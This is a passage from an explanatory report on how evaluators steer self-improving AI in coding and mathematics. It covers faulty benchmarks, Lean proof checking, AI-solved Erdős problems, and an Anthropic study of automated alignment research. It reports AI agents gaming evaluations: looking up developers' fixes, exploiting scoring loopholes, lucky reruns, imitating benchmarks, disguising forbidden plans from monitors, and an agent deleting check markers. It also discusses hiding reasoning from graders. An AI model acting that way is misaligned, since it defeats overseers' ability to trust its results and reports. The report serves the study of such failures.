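OpenAI found more faults in February 2026, when it audited the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit and METR's check measured different things, so they need not contradict each other. A faulty test can reject a correct patch, but many of the patches that fail it may still be wrong.

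*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such faults arise. A test may require a particular function name or the exact words of an error message, or check for behaviour that the task description never mentions. Suppose someone reports that the company's program crashes when a file is missing. A repair that displays "File not found" would work, but it would score zero if the test checks for "No such file", the words the original programmer happened to choose.

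In a self-improvement loop, a faulty test lowers every agent's score and also favors versions that guess or remember the expected wording, since only they can pass it. If correct repairs always failed the 82 faulty tasks, an agent that solved every problem would score about 84%, and any further gain would come from matching details that nobody asked for. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so they can sometimes match these details from memory.

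Other models look up the answers. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, another coding benchmark, leading models began searching both the internet and installed software packages for the developers' own fixes. Scale Labs changed the tasks to prevent this.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a score

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, made FrontierCode to try to measure what METR's maintainers were judging. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects built 150 tasks from their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each task, and wrote down what would make them accept or reject a solution.

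Some criteria are blockers, such as solving the problem and leaving unrelated files unchanged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, the remaining criteria, such as readability, add to the score according to their weight.

Lu and colleagues turned several of the maintainers' demands into checks a computer can run. If an agent writes a test for the bug it repaired, FrontierCode runs that test on the original, faulty program. The test must fail there, because a test that passes with the bug present cannot detect it. Another check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model adapts the benchmark's tests to the names the agent chose, so that sound solutions are not rejected over a name. A language model also judges readability and design, so this part of the score has the weaknesses of any judge.

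One FrontierCode task shows how a check can catch a problem before it happens. The agent had to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so an ordinary test of it would pass the code. But if someone later changed the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. FrontierCode rejected the code because the maintainer had made correct use of the helper a blocker.

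The task writers also tested their own criteria by trying to get a bad solution accepted and by writing unusual but valid solutions to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject them. This should remove the easy tricks, but a self-improvement loop would make far more attempts than one writer can.

When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Newer models soon had similar scores to one another on a revised version, 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that this version gives zero to runs that unfairly used the internet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October 2026, with larger tasks and stricter criteria.

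| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

These six models were separated by less than 8 points on version 1.1 and by almost 22 on version 2.0, where SWE-2 fell from third place to last. An evaluator can therefore stop separating candidates well before any of them gets full marks. Cognition changed the projects, task sizes and grading together, so the scores do not show which change revealed the differences.

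Cognition reports that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, a newer, harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which also makes the 81% figure hard for outsiders to check.

### Which omissions better tests could repair

Routine checks are the easiest to automate. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), a study of stalled contributions to open-source projects, recommends automatic checks for formatting, documentation and the presence of tests before a person reads the code. Reviewers could then spend their time on correctness, design, maintainability and how well the change fits the rest of the program.

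Better tests can also find known kinds of security hole. Suppose the company's agent repairs a page that shows customers their past orders, and the page now looks up an order by the number in the web address. Tests that request a customer's own orders pass, but a customer who changes the number can read other people's orders. Once someone has thought of this hole, a test for it takes a few minutes to write, and the company can run it on every later version. But the company can't write a test for a hole that nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce such weaknesses by accident.

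Agents could write more of the tests themselves, but they don't yet do it reliably. In one part of *SWE Atlas*, agents have to write tests that are missing from real projects, and the best models score below 45%.

Automatic tests can cover very large programs if an exact standard already exists. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and hidden tests compare the two programs' outputs. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

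Longer tasks make a self-improvement loop slower and more expensive. On the same benchmark, one run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. Giving that task once to each of 80 agents, as many as the Darwin search produced, would cost about $208,000 and take more than four years if the runs had to be done one after another. The choice between counting passed tests and requiring all of them also matters more here, because models that fail to rebuild a program still typically pass at least 90% of its tests.

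MirrorCode also doesn't require deciding what to build, because the original program determines that. The company has no such original. Suppose a customer complains that a sales report takes ten minutes to produce. The agent makes it run in one minute and passes every test, but the customer needed only one figure from the report, which a different page could have shown at once. A maintainer who knows the users might notice the mistake in review, but a test written from the complaint would not reveal it. Cognition finds from its work with Devin that models still struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints.

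Human review also has limits. Reviewers accepted only 68% of patches that were already in use, and they can only predict whether code will be easy to change. The company could find out by counting how often its programmers had to return to each repair over the following year, but a loop that ran one round a day would complete another 365 rounds in that time.

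## Self-improvement in mathematics

A mathematical proof covers every case, which no set of tests can do, and a program can check it step by step. A self-improvement loop in mathematics can therefore use a verifier in the strict sense. If the evaluator limits what a loop can select for, that limit should be weakest in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems did settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, but they also produced many correct answers to questions that nobody had meant to ask.

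### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. People or AI systems use it to write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Mathlib, a volunteer-maintained library, supplies standard definitions and proved theorems to build on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally check every result.

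A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is one of the form k + k. If m = a + a and n = b + b, then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), which has the same form. Lean checks that the rules permit each step. If they do, the theorem holds for all even numbers, including those nobody has tried.

The kernel is itself software, and Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. For an important result, the more serious doubts are about whether the formal statement expresses what people meant, whether the theorem matters, and whether the proof explains anything. Lean cannot settle these doubts, because it confirms only that the code proves the formal statement.

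### How a small slip makes a theorem trivial

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone translating it into formal language might write:

For every even n above 2, there are numbers a and b such that a + b = n and, if a is prime, then b is prime.

The last part should require both numbers to be prime. As written, the statement can be proved trivially by choosing a = 0 and b = n, because 0 is not prime and so the condition on b never applies. Lean would accept this proof, and a loop that rewarded accepted proofs would give it the full reward.

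Real mistakes in problem statements are harder to spot. Vaught's conjecture concerns how many different countable structures can satisfy a set of axioms. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, rejected a version of it that follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

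Checking a statement is still much less work than checking its proof, because a statement of a few lines can have a proof millions of lines long. People only have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

### How AlphaProof learned from checked proofs

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, applied AlphaZero's method to Lean, with an accepted proof in place of a win at Go. Its training loop has four steps:

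1. A language model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing millions of formal statements.
2. For each statement, the system searches for a proof or a disproof, one step at a time. A neural network suggests which steps to try, and Lean reports what remains to be proved after each one.
3. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the steps that led to it more probable.
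4. The improved network tries again and solves some of the problems that it failed before.

The translations do not have to be faithful, because the loop rewards skill at proving, and a mistranslated problem can still exercise that skill. If the model turned Goldbach's conjecture into the faulty version above, the proof would be correct but worthless to a number theorist, and a problem this easy would teach the model very little. Faithfulness matters when people want an answer to the original question, so people translated the problems by hand when AlphaProof attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it reached silver-medal level, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

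A problem the system never solves gives it no accepted proof to learn from. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof therefore generated many variants, including easier ones, and trained on those before returning to the original. This resembles the maze experiment, in which training on short mazes made longer ones solvable. The method works only if the system can solve some variants that require skills the original also requires.

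### Programs that score constructions

The solution to some problems is an object instead of a proof. One such problem is to find as many whole numbers as possible between 1 and N such that no two pairs have the same sum. For N = 7, the set {1, 2, 5, 7} qualifies and scores 4. A set containing 1, 2 and 3 scores 0, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. A short program can check any candidate exactly and rank valid sets by score.

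AlphaEvolve suits problems that involve searching for mathematical objects with good numerical properties. A collaboration that included the mathematician Terence Tao used it for such problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve usually evolves a program that searches for the object, so it can improve the search method as well as the result. In earlier work, it looked for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. It matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

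Exact scoring is harder when a condition covers infinitely many points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the scoring program checks it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at every one of those points, even though it is negative everywhere between them. AlphaEvolve's searches found loopholes of this kind in scoring programs that checked a condition at only finitely many points.

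Checking more points would still leave gaps where a function could become negative. A more reliable method is to use a limit on the function's slope to calculate how far it can fall between points. The slope of this function never exceeds about 314, and no point is more than 0.005 from one that the program checks, so the function can fall by at most 314 × 0.005, or about 1.57, in between. If the program requires a value of at least 1.57 at every checked point, it will reject some valid functions, but no function with that slope limit can pass and still become negative. Researchers can handle rounding errors similarly by calculating with ranges that are certain to contain the true values.

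People still have to review AlphaEvolve's output after the search. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes experts checking the numbers and reconstructing missing arguments.

Two benchmarks of open problems, both described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), show how much care such scoring programs need. HorizonMath accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a known number to high precision, which an AI system could achieve by copying the digits into the formula. The benchmark therefore also relies on a language model's judgment to reject such answers. Epoch AI's benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, lost two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, and an estimated 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution in the required form.

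### Training a grader for written proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to write and grade such proofs. Its developers call the grader a verifier, but it judges whether a proof is correct instead of checking it formally as Lean does.

A grader rewarded only for giving the right mark can give it for the wrong reason. If a proof has a real gap in its third step, the grader might fail it because of an imaginary error in the first, and the prover then learns to fix something that was not broken. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the model, added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the faults the grader reports exist. Training then alternates between the grader and the prover, with a better grader used to train a better prover, whose harder proofs are used to train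 the grader further.

The system labels those harder proofs without human graders by spending more computation on each one, having the grader read it repeatedly. Repeated readings can catch a gap that the grader sometimes misses, but not a kind of gap that it never detects. If a proof had a gap of that kind, the system would label it sound, and the next grader would learn to accept similar proofs.

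DeepSeekMath-V2 did well on competition mathematics, where people can compare proofs with known solutions. Research papers are harder to judge. Liu describes a test in which three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a tool in which one agent proposes errors and another checks them, found one while using an older model. Liu helped develop the tool and chose the example, so the test shows that AI reviewers can miss errors, but not how often they do.

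### Correct answers to unintended questions

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In December 2025 DeepMind tried Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 of the open problems. Mathematicians then graded 200 candidate answers. DeepMind reports these results:

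| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 63 logically correct answers, 50 missed the point of the question. A loop that rewarded every logically correct answer would have given about four-fifths of its rewards to those 50. Most of these answers would have been easier to find than real solutions, so training would probably have made them more common.

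*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five of the 13 good answers as apparently new solutions and the other eight as answers to problems that already had published solutions. Liu's later account credits Aletheia with solving four open problems on its own.

The problems are partly at fault, because Erdős often stated questions loosely and relied on readers to see what he meant. Problem 728 is generally recognised as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved without human help and with no existing solution in the literature. But its wording was vague, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the first proof settled one reading of the problem, though no one was sure Erdős had intended that reading. A later proof resolved the problem fully.

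A formal statement makes explicit which reading of a problem was chosen, but that reading may not be the correct one. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an agent's search for formal proofs of 353 Lean statements from Erdős's problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but this unambiguously settled only four of the problems. For another problem, the agent disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under a second, while the version using a third remains open.

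### A fixed set of open problems

AI companies usually announce the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail to solve. To measure the success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open conjectures in advance and gave five models the same budget of $300 per conjecture. They took the Lean statements of 50 conjectures from an existing library and formalised the other 18 themselves. A model succeeded if it proved either the conjecture or its negation.

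Bloom chose or reviewed every formal statement. Where a problem had several readings, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. The agent worked in one isolated environment, and a program called Comparator checked its proof in another. Comparator requires the agent's theorem and every definition behind it to be identical to a trusted copy, so the agent cannot replace the conjecture with an easier one. Only the agent's Lean code leaves its environment, so the agent cannot interfere with the check the way the Darwin search's agent did when it deleted the markers.

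GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures within the budget, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts with Astra, some with more money, brought its total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 to $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
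| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Bloom had picked these problems because a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Erdős posed the first one in 1931. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than solutions to obscure problems that few people had tried.

They also show why a model may learn little from a checker that makes no mistakes. Astra's 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Some may have come close, but Lean gives the same result for an almost complete proof as for a hopeless one, so a self-improvement loop would learn nothing from the difference. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a solution to a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians often value such a result. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, particularly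 if the argument uses standard results that Mathlib lacks.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI also turned to open problems after its models had saturated the mathematics benchmarks it was using, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

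The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. Liu reports that OSVerify later found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. A mistake in a manuscript does not necessarily make its theorem false. Nobody has reported how many of the 372 groups of results have been checked by independent mathematicians. OpenAI did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem, so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

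Mathematicians have examined some earlier claims much more closely. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude. Within a day, other researchers had verified it in Isabelle, another proof checker. Liu notes that experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open.

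### Two proofs about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a fluid that starts smooth must stay smooth. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that it need not, along with a Lean version. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the proof concerns two of the institute's official statements, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Liu distinguishes this from the problem without a force, and reports a dispute about whether the Lean statement captures the informal one.

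In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. In one place, the written paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its bound by a different argument. They say that the Lean code does not show the written proof to be right, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

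Bastounis and colleagues also give a small example of how this happens. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

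If the only training reward is whether Lean accepts the proof, training selects for good Lean code, but the accompanying English explanation can stay wrong or get worse without lowering the score.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof that fluid motion can break down even without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside the team had checked it, and part of the numerical evidence it depends on was still unreleased.

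### Certain but not understood

On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

- Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had carefully vetted it.
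- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

This is about as much certainty as a proof of that length can have, but it comes with little explanation. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that Alpöge conceded he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". OpenAI asked five physicists to assess its proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. They confirmed that the Lean code matched the problem, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page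 written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Reading a proof can yield insights that its theorem doesn't state and that make no difference to whether Lean accepts it. Erdős's problem 74 concerns networks in which two colours are almost enough to give every pair of connected points different colours. Astra's Lean theorem establishes only that three colours are enough if the number of exceptions stays within some slowly growing limit. Examining the proof suggested that a limit of about log n / log log n would work, where n is the number of points. Astra's disproof of problem 1 also made more sense to Bloom in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, than in its original form.

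### Can a score measure interest?

Most true mathematical statements are uninteresting. A system that invents its own problems could prove endless facts about particular large numbers and get a perfect score for each, so it needs some way to choose what to work on. Chen and colleagues treat this choice as a separate problem from verification, because even a perfect checker does not show which questions are worth answering.

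People have tried to write down rules for choosing which mathematical ideas to pursue. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred hand-written rules about what makes an idea interesting. It started from simple concepts such as sets and arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. It then produced less and less of value, and Lenat concluded that it needed new rules for the concepts it had reached.

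Human judgement adapts more easily but is slow and personal. Erdős offered cash prizes that reflected how hard or important he thought a problem was. Bloom's list includes many problems with large prizes but leaves out others, and many of its problems have no prize. Bloom calls his selection "very personal and subjective", and seven of the problems concern a single favourite topic. In the second round of First Proof, another test of AI on research problems, thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions for novelty and exposition as well as correctness. A self-improvement loop could not repeat that effort thousands of times a day, though it could train an AI judge on the referees' verdicts.

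Such a judge would learn what mathematicians have found interesting so far. Liu observes that current AI systems mostly work within known techniques, and a judge trained on past judgments might reinforce that tendency by underrating unfamiliar ideas.

Novelty also depends on what other people have published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Literature searches can catch many repeats, but a result can be new and still be uninteresting.

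### Later use as a delayed score

Mathematicians often judge an idea by what others do with it. Lean could make part of this measurable, because a program can list exactly which earlier theorems a proof depends on. A self-improvement loop could then score a theorem by how many later proofs use it, much as the Huxley search scores an agent by its descendants.

Counting how often a theorem is used would not measure its importance well. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in eleven days*. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The agents used 97% of the intermediate theorems they proved (29,500 of 30,300), so use within the project hardly separates the important ones from the rest.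 A count across many projects would rank basic facts such as a + b = b + a highly.

A better count of the later proofs that use a theorem would include only those by independent groups and give more weight to results that make hard problems solvable. A theorem used in three proofs from separate research groups is probably more useful than one used in 40 proofs from the same loop. The count could still be gamed if a loop could write the later proofs itself.

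The delay is harder to remove. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so a score based on later use would have taken about four decades to reflect that success. Developers could train a model on older papers to predict which results people would later use. Its predictions would be available immediately, but the model would be another judge, and a self-improvement loop could learn to produce theorems that only look useful.

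AI mathematicians could also shorten the wait by building on one another's theorems within days. The score would then measure what helps AI systems prove more theorems, whether or not it also helps people understand mathematics.

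## How far choosing the evaluator steers the system

If mathematicians scored theorems by how often AI systems reused them, they would get reusable theorems, though perhaps not the ones they had hoped for. Their choice would still have influenced what the systems produced. The argument that people can steer a self-improving system by choosing its evaluator has four premises:

1. The loop keeps what scores well.
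2. People write the score.
3. The score registers what they care about.
4. The system cannot alter or fool the evaluator.

If all four are true, people can decide what a system becomes good at without being able to do the work themselves. If the score doesn't measure what they care about, they still steer the system, but in the wrong direction. If the system can fool the evaluator, they may have no influence over what it becomes good at.

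### A deliberate attempt to steer

Some of the best evidence that steering works comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults of language models and had AI agents look for ways to train each one out. The faults included deception, reward hacking, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

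For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing any result, and run it for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

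Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program measured the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that training had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. It would lose to a method that closed half the gap on all three, which would score 50%. The program also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

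### The loop keeps what scores well

Scores rose for all ten faults. Scores also rose when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 hours on H100 chips to find the best mix of training data for a small model that works with images and text. Hugging Face kept the model, the training code and the tests fixed. The agent's mix scored 62.8% overall, compared with 58.8% for the best mix that Hugging Face's own researchers had found after more than 200,000 chip hours.

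Part of such a gain can be luck. The Anthropic agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, so luck would add about 8 points to the top score if the methods were equally good and the measurements had a standard deviation of 3 points.

The source of the proposals also partly steers the system, because a loop can keep only what its agents propose. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, the literature had narrowed the search before the program scored anything. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that dominated the published research. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on preferred and rejected answers.

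The researchers widened it again in two further runs by letting an agent try only methods that a judge considered new enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in separate audits the one for power seeking did much better and the one for sycophancy did worse.

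### People write the score

People chose the ten faults and the benchmarks. They also tried to steer the agents by telling them which idea to pursue. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and started one run from each idea. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so starting from a human idea made no measurable difference.

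Human ideas also did worse on their own. On all seven faults for which people had proposed something, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and no chance to revise it after seeing a result. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven faults, where no human idea both improved the score and passed the test for general abilities.

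The main difficulty with this premise is that people cannot write a score for a fault they have not noticed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Agents then have no score to improve. They suggest training a model on past generations of AI systems to predict which faults the next generation will have. People could use its predictions to decide what to measure, but a kind of fault with no precedent would be hard to predict from past generations.

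### The score registers what people care about

A benchmark for deception matters only if a model that does well on it also deceives less elsewhere. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this by keeping one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI system plays out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, in conversations of up to five turns. The selected methods did better than the original model for almost every fault and conversation length. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

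When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The designers' choice to test each fault in several ways therefore determined whether the loop changed the model's behaviour or only its answers to one kind of question.

In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, gave that version a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Petri was the target this time, so the score was no longer an independent check, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

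Nobody has tested whether these improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The methods may also have harmed abilities outside the three that the program checked. The agents could try hundreds of ideas only because each took half an hour to train. Faults that appear after days of work would take far longer to measure, so safety could improve more slowly than capabilities with quicker feedback.

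The more serious objection concerns research that has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. AI agents could produce convincing results, and a convincing safety assessment based on them, with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe system, even if no agent had tried to sabotage the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research.

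### The system cannot alter or fool the evaluator

The Anthropic study had unusually good safeguards against cheating. The agents never saw the test examples, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmarks. One AI monitor read each method's code before it ran, looking for benchmark data or help from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the written description and rejected the method if the two differed.

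A later search of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer would not recognize it. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None was the method that the researchers reported.

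The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. AI agents in other experiments have gone further and probed the systems that scored them. An agent that pursued reward harder might tamper with the scoring or select only the runs that made it look best, so the low rate may not hold for more capable agents.

### Leaving the reasoning out of the score

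The monitor also read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In one, an agent described its reruns as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Such admissions are useful only as long as training does not reward a model for leaving them out.

OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from the automated graders it uses in training. The idealised formula for reinforcement learning shows why this could help. Suppose a model fakes repairs in two ways that pass the tests equally often, the first with the plan to fake written in its reasoning and the second with no mention of it. If a grader reads the reasoning and deducts 0.2 for the written plan, then with β at 0.1 training multiplies the odds of the second kind relative to the first by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the grader sees only the repair, both kinds score the same and training leaves the odds unchanged.

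This steers the system by omission, removing one pressure towards disguise without adding any towards openness. OpenAI reported that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, meaning how well its reasoning reveals what it is doing, still fell.

Like other unscored qualities, monitorability can decline as a side effect of training. For example, if brief reasoning happened to lead to correct answers slightly more often, training would shorten the reasoning and a monitor would have less to read. Developers could score monitorability, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest letting agents optimise benchmarks for it. Developers could then steer it like any other scored trait, but a model might learn to write reasoning that scores well on the benchmark without revealing more.

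### A faster program and the pace of research

Self-improvement would have its largest effects if a loop could improve AI research itself. Parts of that work can be measured very well. For example, Anthropic has timed how much its models can speed up a piece of training code, and the speedup has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times. But Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress.

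The two findings are compatible. Suppose that work on training code takes up 10% of the time needed to develop a better model, and the other stages cannot run at the same time. If that work becomes 3 times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (0.9 + 0.1/3) ≈ 1.07 times as fast.

Making training code 52 times faster speeds up the overall work only about 1.11 times, and even instant training code would not raise that much. To double the overall speed, AI would have to speed up at least half of the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

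Overall progress would be a poor score for a self-improvement loop because it is slow to appear and has several causes. METR (2026) notes that measuring AI's share of progress requires separate estimates of the shares from human research and computing power, and that progress becomes visible only once a finished model has the new capabilities.

Companies therefore measure parts of the work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Staff may also have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved.

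The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. However, one specialist in pretraining said an agent had suggested important ideas. The researchers also rated themselves better than the agents at choosing promising directions, though one doubted that this advantage would last.

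### Research without a benchmark

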